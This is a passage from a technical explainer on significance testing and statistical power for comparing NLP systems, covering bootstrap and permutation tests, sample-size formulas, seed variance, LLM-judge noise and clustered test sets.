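| 1 and 2 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.029 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.028 | 0.079 | 0.039 | 0.078 |
| 1 and 6 | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.026 |

The bootstrap p-values are about half the randomization p-values. Riezler and Maxwell concluded that the bootstrap is more prone to Type I errors and recommended randomization. Many later papers cited them for this recommendation.

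Graham and colleagues found the likely cause in the published pseudo-code. The randomization test counts large gaps in both directions. The bootstrap takes the absolute value of each redrawn gap before subtracting the average, so no redrawn gap below the average can count. In effect, Riezler and Maxwell had compared a one-sided bootstrap with a two-sided randomization test. The last column shows that doubling the bootstrap p-values removes the difference, and that the bootstrap is then the more conservative test in two of the five comparisons.

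The experiment had another weakness that doubling does not fix. All five comparisons involve the first variant and the same test set, so they come close to being one observation. At the usual 0.05 level, the randomization test also rejected equality in four of the five, counting the one at exactly 0.05. Either the first variant was not equal to the others or its score was unusual on these sentences. Estimating a Type I error rate requires many independent comparisons between systems known to be equal.

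Kotawala simulated pairs of equally accurate systems with right-or-wrong scores on 500 inputs, using 1,500 pairs for each of five settings. The paired bootstrap, which rejected the null hypothesis whenever the 95% interval excluded zero, had a Type I error rate within 0.9 percentage points of 5% in every setting. The McNemar tests were within 1.1 points. When Graham and colleagues applied randomization, a corrected bootstrap and Koehn's procedure to real translation systems, the three tests led to almost identical conclusions. The evidence that randomization gives fewer false alarms than the bootstrap is therefore weak, at least for test sets of several hundred inputs on which the systems often differ.

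### Very small test sets and rare differences

The bootstrap produces too many false alarms on small test sets. For the ten differences, dropping 2.5% of the redrawn averages at each end leaves an interval from 0.5 to 3.4 points, while the t-test's interval runs from 0.25 to 3.75. The bootstrap interval is too narrow for two reasons. Redrawing from ten values understates their scatter by about 5%, because it in effect divides the sum of squares by 10 where the t-test divides by 9. Cutting off 2.5% at each end also ignores how poorly ten values determine the scatter, which the t-test allows for by widening its interval from 1.96 to 2.26 standard errors on each side. If the differences are normally distributed, a 95% bootstrap interval excludes zero for about 10% of pairs of equal systems when there are ten inputs, and for about 5.4% when there are 100. Hesterberg warns in *What Teachers Should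 Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) that this interval "badly under-covers in small samples" and that better alternatives exist. One is the studentized bootstrap, which redraws the t statistic instead of the average. Kotawala notes that it is more accurate in theory but keeps the simpler version, which was accurate enough at 500 inputs.

A large test set can behave like a small one if the two systems give nearly identical output. Suppose A and B are two versions of one summarizer, and a judge marks each summary as right or wrong. The verdicts differ on only 5 of 500 articles, all in A's favor. If the systems were equal, all five verdicts would go the same way with probability 2/32, so the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.063. The permutation test gives the same answer, because flipping the other 495 pairs changes nothing. The bootstrap fails to put A ahead only when a redrawn set contains none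 of the five articles, which happens 0.7% of the time. Doubling this for a two-sided test gives p = 0.013, which is far too small for five verdicts. The exact McNemar test is the safer choice for right-or-wrong scores, and Chen and colleagues use it for theirs, noting that it is exact at any sample size.

A large gap can also fail to be significant when a single output accounts for all of it. In a test by Marie and colleagues, sabotaging one sentence lowered a translation system's score by 6.8 BLEU points. Any given sentence is missing from about 37% of bootstrap test sets, and on those the original and sabotaged outputs tie. The original can therefore win on at most about 63% of the sets, short of the 95% needed for significance. In the permutation test, every shuffle gives a gap of 6.8 points in one direction or the other, as large as the observed gap, so p is 1. The results of both tests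 depend on how many segments contribute to the gap.

### Settings and software

Random redrawing adds a little noise to the p-value, and the amount depends on the number of redraws. If the true p-value is 0.05, a run of 1,000 shuffles will usually give something between 0.036 and 0.064. With 10,000 the range narrows to 0.046 to 0.054, and with 100,000 to 0.049 to 0.051. Koehn used 1,000, and that number is still common. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses 1,000 redraws in its tests of statistics that have only one value per dataset. O'Connor advises 10,000 to 100,000. The slow part, the metric's text processing, runs only once, so there is rarely a reason to use fewer. For BLEU, it is enough to store each sentence's match counts and lengths and sum them for each redrawn set, as the small library evaluatio does. For BERTScore or a similar metric, the stored numbers are the segment scores.

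More redraws make the p-value more reproducible, but only more test inputs add information about the systems. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable but no more accurate, and a researcher who tries several seeds on a borderline result can pick one that gives a p-value below 0.05.

The number of redraws also limits how small a nonzero p-value can be. With 5,000 redraws and a doubled tail share, the minimum is 0.0004. The analysis script for *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) sensibly reports "p < 0.001" when two or fewer redraws fall in the tail, and never reports p = 0.

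For translation, the standard tool is sacreBLEU, which computes BLEU, chrF and TER (which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference). It runs both a paired bootstrap and paired approximate randomization, and has done so since version 2.0, according to *Statistical significance testing* (2020), a blog guide for translation researchers. Bestgen's *BootCI* module computes a bootstrap interval for the difference and a permutation test for paired scores, which meets the main need for averaged metrics.

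The Moses translation toolkit includes a script by Fishel, *bootstrap-hypothesis-difference-significance.pl*, which implements Koehn's method according to its opening comment. According to a later comment, Fishel changed the algorithm in 2008 to follow Riezler and Maxwell, and it now computes a p-value. A paper that uses this script and cites Koehn is therefore not reporting Koehn's win share. If the script follows the published pseudo-code literally, its p-values are one-sided, and a reported 0.04 would be about 0.08 in a two-sided test. Papers commonly describe their test as "bootstrap resampling (Koehn, 2004)", which does not specify whether the p-value is one-sided or two-sided.

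## How many test examples are needed

On 500 articles, summarizer A scored 0.6 ROUGE points higher than summarizer B, with p = 0.18. A test of that size would fail to detect a true lead of 0.6 points about three times in four. The researcher could have worked out this risk before running either system. It depends on the size of the true difference, the spread of the paired differences and the number of articles.

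### Deriving the sample size

Let δ be the true mean difference and σ the standard deviation of the paired differences. Over N inputs, the observed mean difference has a standard error of σ/√N, and a two-sided test at the 5% level calls it significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed one would land above that threshold only half the time, so the power would be 50%. A normal variable exceeds the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time. For 80% power, the true difference must therefore lie 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero:

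$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N = \left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Suppose the paired differences have a standard deviation σ of 20 points and the researcher wants to detect a true difference δ of 1 point. The formula gives (2.80 × 20 / 1)², or about 3,140 examples. Detecting half a point would take four times as many, about 12,560, because N grows with the square of σ/δ.

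The same equation gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a test set of fixed size detects with 80% power:

$$\delta_{\min} = \frac{2.80\,\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With σ = 20, a test set of 1,000 examples has a minimum detectable effect of about 1.8 points. For the two summarizers, with σ = 10, the smallest difference that could be reliably detected with 500 articles was 1.25 points. Detecting a difference of 0.6 points would have taken about 2,180 articles.

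The 80% power level is a convention. Raising it to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and requires 34% more examples. The formula treats σ as known, so it slightly underestimates the number of examples needed for very small test sets. For a t-test, adding two examples to the result usually corrects this.

The difficult part is finding σ and a plausible δ before running the experiment. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) suggests three sources: the two systems' results on validation data, the improvements reported in earlier papers, and moderate assumptions when neither is available. Validation data can work very well. Across the models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering benchmark, the accuracy gap between two models on the validation set had a correlation above 0.99 with their gap on the test set. Card et al. used the validation results to predict that 19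 submissions had at least 80% power to show a significant improvement over the previous best, and 14 of the 19 (74%) did. Validation data is less reliable if the researcher has tuned one system heavily on it, because this inflates that system's lead there.

When each output is either right or wrong, a paired difference is 1, −1 or 0, and σ depends on how often the two systems disagree. If they disagree on a share d of the inputs, the variance is d − δ². An appendix to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* works through a case with 500 examples, a true gain of 2 percentage points and disagreement on 10% of examples. The variance is 0.10 − 0.0004 = 0.0996, so by the formula about 1,950 examples are needed. In the paper's simulations, power is about 25% with 500 examples and nearly 80% with 2,000.

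For 500 examples, the formula gives a power of 29%, slightly higher than in the simulation. McNemar's test with a continuity correction, which makes the test a little stricter, would account for the difference. If the systems disagreed on only 2.5% of examples, detecting the same 2-point gain would need only about 480 examples.

### How often Koehn's test sets found a known difference

The formula assumes that a system-level score is an average, which pooled BLEU is not. Koehn measured power for BLEU directly. He cut his 30,000 sentences into 300 test sets of 100 sentences, 100 sets of 300, 50 sets of 600 and 10 sets of 3,000. On each set, he ran his paired bootstrap on the nine pairs of systems and counted how often it found the better one. The table names each system by the language it translated from, and the gap is the difference in BLEU on all 30,000 sentences:

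| Pair | BLEU gap | 100 sentences | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Danish | 0.5 | 7% | 12% | 10% | 30% |
| Spanish, Portuguese | 1.5 | 33% | 60% | 84% | 100% |
| Danish, Greek | 1.6 | 24% | 48% | 74% | 100% |
| Spanish, Danish | 2.0 | 31% | 65% | 96% | 100% |
| Portuguese, Greek | 2.1 | 38% | 68% | 92% | 100% |
| German, Finnish | 2.4 | 53% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Greek, German | 2.7 | 65% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
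| Danish, German | 4.3 | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Greek, Finnish | 5.1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The test usually missed a 2.0-point gap with 100 sentences but almost always detected it with 600. Even with 3,000 sentences, it detected the 0.5-point gap in only three of ten test sets, so that 30% rate is rough. Koehn's 95% rule is also looser than a standard two-sided test, which makes all the detection rates somewhat higher than that test would give.

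The formula still works for BLEU if σ stands for an effective scatter, the standard error multiplied by √N. Koehn's rule in effect requires a gap of at least 1.645 standard errors. On 300 sentences, the 2.0-point gap met this threshold 65% of the time, which implies that it was about 2.03 standard errors. The standard error is then 0.99 BLEU points and the effective scatter about 17. With that scatter, the gap should be detected on 32% of the 100-sentence sets and 89% of the 600-sentence sets. Koehn observed 31% and 96%, so detection rates grow with test-set size roughly as the square-root rule predicts.

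The scatter differs between pairs, however. Spanish and Portuguese had a smaller gap than Danish and Greek (1.5 points against 1.6), yet the tests detected it more often at every size below 3,000. The implied scatter is about 14 for Spanish and Portuguese and 17 for Danish and Greek. This is probably because Spanish and Portuguese are closely related, so the two systems tend to do well and badly on the same sentences.

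### Power by simulation

Koehn could count detections because he had 30,000 sentences that his systems had not trained on. Card and colleagues point out that translation researchers seldom have so much, because they use most of the available translated text for training. They estimate power by simulation instead:

1. Choose the significance test and assume a true difference between the systems.
2. Define a random process that generates test results with that difference and a realistic amount of scatter.
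3. Generate thousands of artificial test sets of the planned size and run the test on each.
4. Count the share of test sets on which the test finds a significant difference in the right direction. This share is the power.

For an average over many segments, the simulation gives the same result as the formula. Unlike the formula, it works for any score and any test, provided the researcher can write a believable step 2.

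For BLEU, Card and colleagues build step 2 from the permutation test. Swapping the two systems' translations of only one sentence changes the BLEU gap between the systems by a small amount, $e_i$. These effects are not strictly independent, because BLEU pools its counts over the whole test set. But when Card and colleagues swapped many sentences at once in the WMT English-to-German test sets from 2016 to 2019, the gap changed by almost exactly the sum of the individual effects. An artificial test set can therefore be a list of $n$ effects, without any text.

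Some of the effects are exactly zero, as when both systems produce the same translation. The others roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than the normal distribution. If the true gap is Δ, the model is

$$e_i = 0 \ \text{ with probability } P_0, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Laplace}\!\left(\frac{-2\Delta}{n(1-P_0)},\ \frac{b_0}{n}\right) \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

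The first number in the brackets is the mean. Swapping every sentence turns a gap of Δ into −Δ, so the effects must add up to −2Δ on average, which determines the mean. The second number is the scale, which sets the spread. It shrinks as the test set grows because each sentence then contributes less to the total, but $b_0$ does not depend on the size of the test set.

Card and colleagues fitted $P_0$ and $b_0$ to four pairs of published translation models. Some were Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and some were convolutional networks, an older design. The years in the first column of the table are those of the WMT data on which each model was trained. The last two columns are calculations from the fitted values, not results from the paper:

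| Models compared | Test set | BLEU gap | $P_0$ | $b_0$ | Power for 1 point, 2,000 sentences | Sentences for 0.5 points, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, 2019 and 2018 data | 2019 | 4.3 | 0.19 | 23.7 | 84% | 7,100 |
| Transformers, 2018 and 2016 data | 2018 | 4.2 | 0.09 | 29.4 | 62% | 12,300 |
| Transformer, 2016 data; convolutional, 2017 data | 2017 | 1.3 | 0.12 | 22.5 | 85% | 7,000 |
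| Transformer, 2016 data; convolutional, 2014 data | 2016 | 7.6 | 0.10 | 27.6 | 68% | 10,800 |

Using the average of the four fits, Card and colleagues conclude that a typical test set of 2,000 sentences has about 75% power to detect a difference of 1 BLEU point.

A hand calculation gives the same answer. The averages are $P_0$ = 0.125 and $b_0$ = 25.8. A Laplace variable with scale $b$ has a variance of $2b^2$. The test set has about $n(1-P_0)$ nonzero effects, and the observed gap is half their sum with the sign reversed, so its standard error is

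$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{n(1-P_0)\cdot 2\left(\frac{b_0}{n}\right)^2} = b_0\sqrt{\frac{1-P_0}{2n}} = 25.8\sqrt{\frac{0.875}{4{,}000}} \approx 0.38.$$

With 2,000 sentences, a difference of one BLEU point is 2.62 standard errors, which is 0.66 above the significance threshold of 1.96, so the power is about 75%. The power to detect half a point is only about 26%. The effective standard deviation per sentence is 0.38 × √2,000 ≈ 17 points, so detecting half a point with 80% power takes about 9,150 sentences, a figure also calculated from the paper's averages.

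The effective scatter matches the 17 points implied by Koehn's Spanish–Danish comparison, although he published 16 years earlier and his systems translated in the other direction, into English. The close match is partly luck, since Koehn's other pairs imply values from about 13 to 18 and the four fits in the table range from 15 to 20. In both sources, detecting a difference of half a BLEU point requires thousands of sentences, several times the size of a typical test set. Researchers planning a study should fit the model to similar systems in their own language pair, because Card and colleagues had data only for English to German.

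### Rules of thumb and similar systems

Many researchers judge a gap by a rule of thumb instead of calculating power. In translation, a common rule was that a gap becomes significant at about half a BLEU point. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested whether such thresholds are reliable, using the outputs of the 58 summarizers in the 2008 Text Analysis Conference on a test set of 48 document collections. They ran their bootstrap on every pair of systems and found 47 pairs with a p-value between 0.04 and 0.06. The ROUGE gap was below 1.10 points in 95% of these borderline pairs, so they took 1.10 as the threshold. A larger gain on the same test set would probably be significant.

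This is useful for reading an old paper whose system outputs are no longer available. It doesn't transfer to other test sets, because the gap needed for significance shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs. If the scatter stayed the same, ten times as many document collections would reduce the required gap from 1.10 to about 0.35. Slides from TALEP (2021), a language-processing group in Marseille, quote the 2012 paper's statement that "simple thresholds are not a replacement for significance tests".

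The threshold also depends on how much the two systems resemble each other. Notes from a reading group at ÚFAL (2013), the computational linguistics institute of Charles University in Prague, give BLEU thresholds of 0.28 for related systems and 0.37 for unrelated ones on a German-to-English test set of 2,034 sentences. For word alignment, which matches the words of a sentence to those of its translation, the thresholds were 0.50 and 1.12 points of alignment error.

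Fewer examples are needed when two systems' scores are more strongly correlated, because the variance of the paired differences shrinks as the covariance grows. Suppose that each system's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the correlation between the systems is 0.5, the paired differences also have a standard deviation of 20, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 3,140 examples. If the correlation is 0.9, the standard deviation of the differences falls to 8.9, and about 630 examples are enough.

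In the summarization data, many pairs of systems from the same research group reached significance at smaller score gaps than pairs from different groups. O'Connor asks in his lecture whether this reflects something about the researchers or just paired testing working correctly. The covariance argument supports the second explanation, since two versions of one group's system probably share most of their code and make many of the same mistakes.

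Similarity between systems may also explain why the BLEU thresholds of 2012 are so much lower than the estimates of Card and colleagues. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues use a one-sided p-value, which reaches 0.05 at 1.645 standard errors. With a standard error of 0.38 BLEU points, a gap would need to be about 0.63 to be significant, yet their threshold for unrelated systems was 0.37. The effective scatter of their borderline pairs was therefore mostly below 10 points, not 17. Systems entered in the same competition in 2010 were probably more alike than a Transformer and a convolutional network, or than two systems translating from different languages. Assuming a scatter of 17 for two such similar systems would lead to a test set almost three times as large as necessary. Using 0.37 as the threshold for dissimilar systems would produce many false positives.

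A small change to a system usually leaves most outputs unchanged, so σ is small, but δ tends to be small too. The required number of examples depends on the ratio of σ to δ, so comparing a new version with a similar old one may still take many examples.

### Formulas for paired scores

Kotawala found the median saving factor of 2.15 by comparing the sample-size formula above with an unpaired formula that Miller published in 2024, using 40 pairs of language models. Kotawala also checked that the paired formula gives the intended power. For three pairs with gaps of 6 to 10 percentage points, he computed the required number of examples, drew test sets of that size from the real scores 1,000 times and ran McNemar's test on each. The tests detected the difference in 80 to 83% of the draws. With 20% fewer examples, the power fell below 80%, as expected.

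Researchers who have only an unpaired calculator may be tempted to take its answer and multiply it by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two systems' scores. Kotawala shows that this shortcut can halve the required number. Suppose that two systems have accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30. The variance of the paired differences is

$$0.65 \times 0.35 + 0.60 \times 0.40 - 2 \times 0.30 \times \sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35 \times 0.60 \times 0.40} \approx 0.327,$$

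and the sample-size formula gives 1,028 examples. The shortcut starts from 736 examples per system, multiplies by 0.70 and arrives at 515. A test on 515 examples has a power of only about 51%.

The starting number of 736 is wrong because it accounts for the scatter of only one system's scores and treats the other system's accuracy as a known constant. If the correlation were zero, the variance would be 0.4675, and the formula would give about 1,470 examples per system, twice as many. Multiplying 1,470 by 0.70 gives about 1,030, which is correct. The shortcut is therefore safe with a calculator that allows for the scatter of both systems' scores, and Kotawala found that the Python library statsmodels does.

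Kotawala reports 736 from a standard textbook formula, the program G\*Power and the R package pwr. Kotawala considers these tools correct and says the user's mistake is multiplying their result by 1 − ρ. But 736 is the number for testing one system against a fixed accuracy, so the three results may come from a one-sample setting. Calculators for two groups normally return about 1,470 per system. A researcher can check a calculator by entering 65% and 60%, and if it returns that larger number, multiplying by 1 − ρ is valid. Kotawala does not claim that any published study has made the mistake.

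### What happens when the test set is too small

A small test set often misses real differences and exaggerates the ones it finds. On the 500 articles, the standard error is 0.45 points, so only a gap larger than 0.88 is significant. If A's true lead is 0.6 points, every significant result in A's favor must overstate it by at least 46%. The average significant gap would be about 1.15 points, 1.9 times the true difference. Gelman and Carlin named this exaggeration a Type M (magnitude) error. Card and colleagues get the same factor for the 2-point accuracy gain on 500 examples, where a significant result would show a gain of about 4 points on average. With 2,000 examples, the factor falls to 1.1.

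A Type S error is a significant result with the wrong sign. On 500 articles, about 0.2% of significant results have the wrong sign when the true lead is 0.6 points. If the true lead were only 0.1 points, about one significant result in four would favor the worse system, and the average significant gap would be about ten times the true one. Koehn's experiment compared the Portuguese and Danish systems on test sets of 100 sentences. At the 95% significance level, 7% of the sets correctly favored Portuguese and 2% wrongly favored Danish, so two of every nine significant results were wrong.

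Journals and conferences tend to publish significant results, so exaggerated gains accumulate in the literature. A researcher who takes δ from published papers may therefore make the next test set too small as well. Card and colleagues examined 57 claims of improvement on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding benchmarks scored by accuracy, and estimate that 46% of the comparisons had at least 80% power. On the paraphrase benchmark MRPC, which has 1,725 test examples, the minimum detectable effect was 1.62 percentage points, but the claimed improvements averaged 0.63 points. Card and colleagues suggest enlarging or retiring such benchmarks. They also found that many human evaluations were too small.

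Computing power from the observed difference after an experiment adds no information, because the result depends only on the p-value. A p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives an "observed power" of about 50%, and any larger p-value gives less, so reporting low observed power alongside a non-significant difference repeats the same fact. The 27% for the 500 articles would be the experiment's actual power only if the true lead, which is unknown, equaled the observed 0.6 points.

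Card and colleagues allow one exception, for claims about only this particular test set, where the observed difference is the true difference. The exception does not cover most papers, because they are meant to support conclusions about new text. After a nonsignificant result, the useful numbers are the confidence interval and the minimum detectable effect, which is 1.25 points here.

Anyone who keeps adding articles and testing after each batch will eventually get a significant result, even if the systems are equal. After a first test on 500 articles, the simplest sound option is to collect about 2,180 new ones and test only those.

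Kotawala puts the observed gap into the sample-size formula, then divides the number of examples in the benchmark by the number needed to detect a gap that large with 80% power. He notes that for a single pair of systems, this ratio gives no information beyond the p-value, because it equals the squared test statistic divided by 7.85. Of his 40 pairs, 11 had a ratio below 1, including all seven with a gap of 2 percentage points or less. All 23 pairs with a gap above 5 points had a ratio above 1.

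The comparison of gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B just reached significance (p = 0.049 by the approximate McNemar test), with a test set about half as large as a researcher would choose when planning to detect a gap of that size. This is generally true of gaps that just reach significance.

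## Repeated training runs, related sentences and many comparisons

The tests described so far account only for chance in the choice of test inputs. In the comparison of two summarizers on 500 articles, A and B each come from a single training run, and another run might have scored higher or lower. The standard error treats the 500 articles as unrelated, but they all come from a few newspapers, while the system's users may need summaries of court rulings. The researcher also probably ran more than one test. Ignoring any of these problems can make the evidence from a p-value look stronger than it is.

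### Training the same system again

Translation systems in 2011 combined several component scores, and an optimizer set the weight of each score by searching for the highest BLEU on a development set. The search involved random steps, so two runs on identical data ended with different weights and different translations. In *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation*, Clark, Dyer and colleagues (2011) ran the optimizer 300 times for each of two Chinese-to-English systems and 50 times for each of two German-to-English systems.

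The Chinese systems averaged 48.4 and 49.9 BLEU, with standard deviations between runs of 0.5 and 0.4, so a high-scoring run of the worse system could match a low-scoring run of the better one. The German systems averaged 18.5 and 18.7, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. The gap between single runs of the two German systems therefore has a standard deviation of about √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22 points, about as large as the average gap of 0.2. If the scores are roughly normal, the worse system would score higher in nearly one comparison in five. Averaging three runs of each system would cut that to about 6%. These two estimates are rough because the published standard deviations have only one digit.

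Clark and colleagues then tested individual pairs of runs with approximate randomization:

| Runs compared | p, Chinese | p, German |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring run of the worse system, low-scoring run of the better | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Median run of each | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Low-scoring run of the worse system, high-scoring run of the better | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| 5 random runs of each | 0.001–0.034 | 0.001–0.38 |
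| 50 random runs of each | 0.001 | 0.001–0.33 |

A researcher who trained each German system once could have reported any p-value from 0.003 to 0.95. The last two rows use a version of the test for several runs, which pools the translations of each sentence from all runs and shuffles them between the two systems. The ranges cover 95% of 250 simulated experiments. Clark and colleagues recommend at least three optimizer runs per system, and more when the expected improvement is small.

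Their test has a weakness if it moves each translation independently, as the description implies. The shuffled gaps then shrink as the number of runs grows, even when the set of sentences stays the same. With 50 runs, the test can therefore detect a difference that exists only on these sentences. This shuffling also breaks up the runs, so an advantage that one run has on every sentence averages out of the shuffled gaps.

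Training a neural network involves chance. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the trained part and the order of the data. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. That range of 7.7 points exceeded every effect of data and training recipe they had been trying to interpret. From the standard deviation of 4.4 points, they calculate that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 training runs per recipe, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. These run counts are only a guide, because a standard deviation estimated from three runs is very imprecise (the 95% interval for this one is 2.3 to 28 points).

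*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a similar result for harmful answers. In its most extreme case, the same fine-tuning of a small Llama model gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Neither study used a text metric, so the variation between seeds may be quite different for ROUGE or BLEU.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose a researcher trains each summarizer $R$ times, pairs the runs arbitrarily and scores all of them on the same $N$ articles. This gives a table of paired differences with a row for each article and a column for each pair of runs. The variance of the overall average gap is

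$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{input}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{RN}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ is how much the gap varies between pairs of runs when there are unlimited articles, $\sigma^2_{\text{input}}$ is how much it varies between articles when there are unlimited runs, and $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ is the variation specific to one run on one article. The variance of the column averages estimates $\sigma^2_{\text{run}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}/N$, and the variance of the row averages estimates $\sigma^2_{\text{input}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}/R$. The variance of what remains in the table after subtracting the row and column averages estimates $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$.

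In the running example, the paired differences have a variance of 100. Suppose that half of it is $\sigma^2_{\text{input}}$ and half $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$, and that retraining moves each system's ROUGE score by a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so that $\sigma^2_{\text{run}} = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$:

| Runs per system | Articles | Usual standard error | True standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
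| 1 | 50,000 | 0.045 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 500 | – | 0.47 |
| 10 | 500 | – | 0.40 |

With one run of each system, the true standard error cannot fall below 0.71, however many articles are used. On 50,000 articles, two training recipes that are equally good on average would show a "significant" difference about 90% of the time. The two trained models really do differ, but the test result is not reliable evidence that the recipes do. A company choosing between two finished models can rely on the usual test, but a paper claiming that a new training method helps needs several runs of both methods.

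### Sampled outputs and language-model judges

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same model writes a different summary each time. For creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes about 11% of the variance in output originality and 34% of the variance in output quantity to repeated sampling from the same model with the same prompt.

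This randomness is less dangerous than a training seed because it affects each article separately, so the usual standard error of the 500 paired differences already includes it. It does reduce power. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes the variance due to the choice of questions from the variance due to sampling answers. In paired comparisons of language models on tasks with right or wrong answers, the sampling variance was usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical paired comparison needs a gap of 8 points for significance with one answer per problem, but only 2 to 4 points if the researcher averages over many answers.

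Wang also criticizes the common practice of running a benchmark several times and reporting the standard deviation of the totals as the error bar. This measures only the variation from sampling answers, because the questions are the same in every run. That variation can be estimated far more precisely from the scatter of answers to each question, but this method does not work for training seeds, because a seed affects all the questions together. When Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, more pairs differed significantly than expected by chance on NQ, and fewer did on HellaSwag.

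LLM judges also add randomness. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. The median question had a lower rate, 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but on 8 of the 29 questions the rate was above 20%. A majority vote needed 11 verdicts to match the 50-verdict majority with 95% probability. These figures are probably high for everyday use, because Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality and shuffled their order between trials. Some of the changes may therefore reflect a preference for whichever answer came first.

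Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight models as judges three times each on several benchmarks. The most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of MT-Bench conversations. On a benchmark of factual consistency in summaries, a majority vote of three runs was 1 to 3 points more accurate than a single run for every judge. Turning off random sampling made the verdicts repeatable but slightly less accurate than those from a typical single run.

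Over many inputs, such flips mostly cancel out. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, ran its judge ten times on 200 items per task. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which is still about the size of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking.

The choice of judge and the wording of its prompt, by contrast, affect all the inputs at once. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows by simulation that confidence intervals that do not account for these choices become less reliable as the number of items grows. In a safety benchmark with 141 items and three judges, differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, while repeated calls to the same judge accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts on each item reduced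 the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

Those percentages apply to a single average rating. When the same judge scores both A and B, the judge's general strictness lowers both scores equally and doesn't change the gap. The gap can still reflect a judge's tendency to favor one system, for example because the judge gives longer answers higher scores. Researchers can check for this by computing the gap separately for each judge.

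### Sentences that belong together

Koehn split his 30,000 parliamentary sentences into 100 blocks of 300 consecutive sentences and scored the Spanish-to-English system on each. BLEU ranged from 21% to 37%. It ranged only from 27% to 31% on the 100 test sets in his bootstrap experiment, each made of every hundredth sentence. Topic, style and the speaker's original language tend to stay the same over many sentences in a row, so the sentences in a block tend to be similarly hard to translate.

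The usual correction is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average:

$$\mathrm{DE} = 1 + (\bar m - 1)\,\rho_c,$$

where $\bar m$ is the average number of inputs in a cluster and $\rho_c$ is the correlation between two inputs from the same cluster. Dividing the number of inputs by DE gives the number of independent inputs that would be equally informative.

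The scores of Koehn's 100 blocks span 16 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.2. His bootstrap intervals for the spread-out test sets imply a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.4 for independent sentences. The design effect, the ratio of the two variances, is therefore between about 5 and 9, so 300 consecutive sentences gave about as much information as 35 to 60 independent ones. With 300 sentences per block, a correlation of only 0.01 to 0.03 between sentences in the same block produces an effect that large.

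When comparing two systems on related sentences, what matters is the correlation between their paired score differences. This is usually smaller than the correlation between the scores themselves, because pairing removes the difficulty that the two systems share, but it can still inflate the false positive rate. Suppose a test set has 1,000 sentences from 80 articles, and differences within an article have a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 2.15, so the 1,000 sentences are equivalent to about 465 independent ones. A test that treats all 1,000 as independent finds a significant difference between equal systems about 18% of the time instead of 5%.

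The cluster bootstrap does not require estimating the correlation. It draws 80 articles with replacement, rather than 1,000 sentences, and keeps all the sentences of each article. The rest of the procedure stays the same, so the method also works for pooled BLEU. The equivalent in a permutation test is to swap the two systems' outputs for a whole article at once. When the text has no natural divisions, as in a long transcript, the block bootstrap draws stretches of consecutive sentences. Zhu covers it as a remedy for dependence within a test set. The blocks must be long enough that sentences in different blocks are nearly unrelated. Both methods need a fair number of clusters, since resampling six articles gives little information about how articles vary.

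Kotawala applied the design effect to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For four of the nine neighbouring pairs among the ten best models on a public leaderboard, the benchmark was too small to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. Allowing for clustering by subject raised this to six pairs. The models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart, and by the ordinary calculation 432 questions were enough to separate them. But the gap was concentrated in certain subjects, so the design effect was 31.5 and the required number rose to 13,621.

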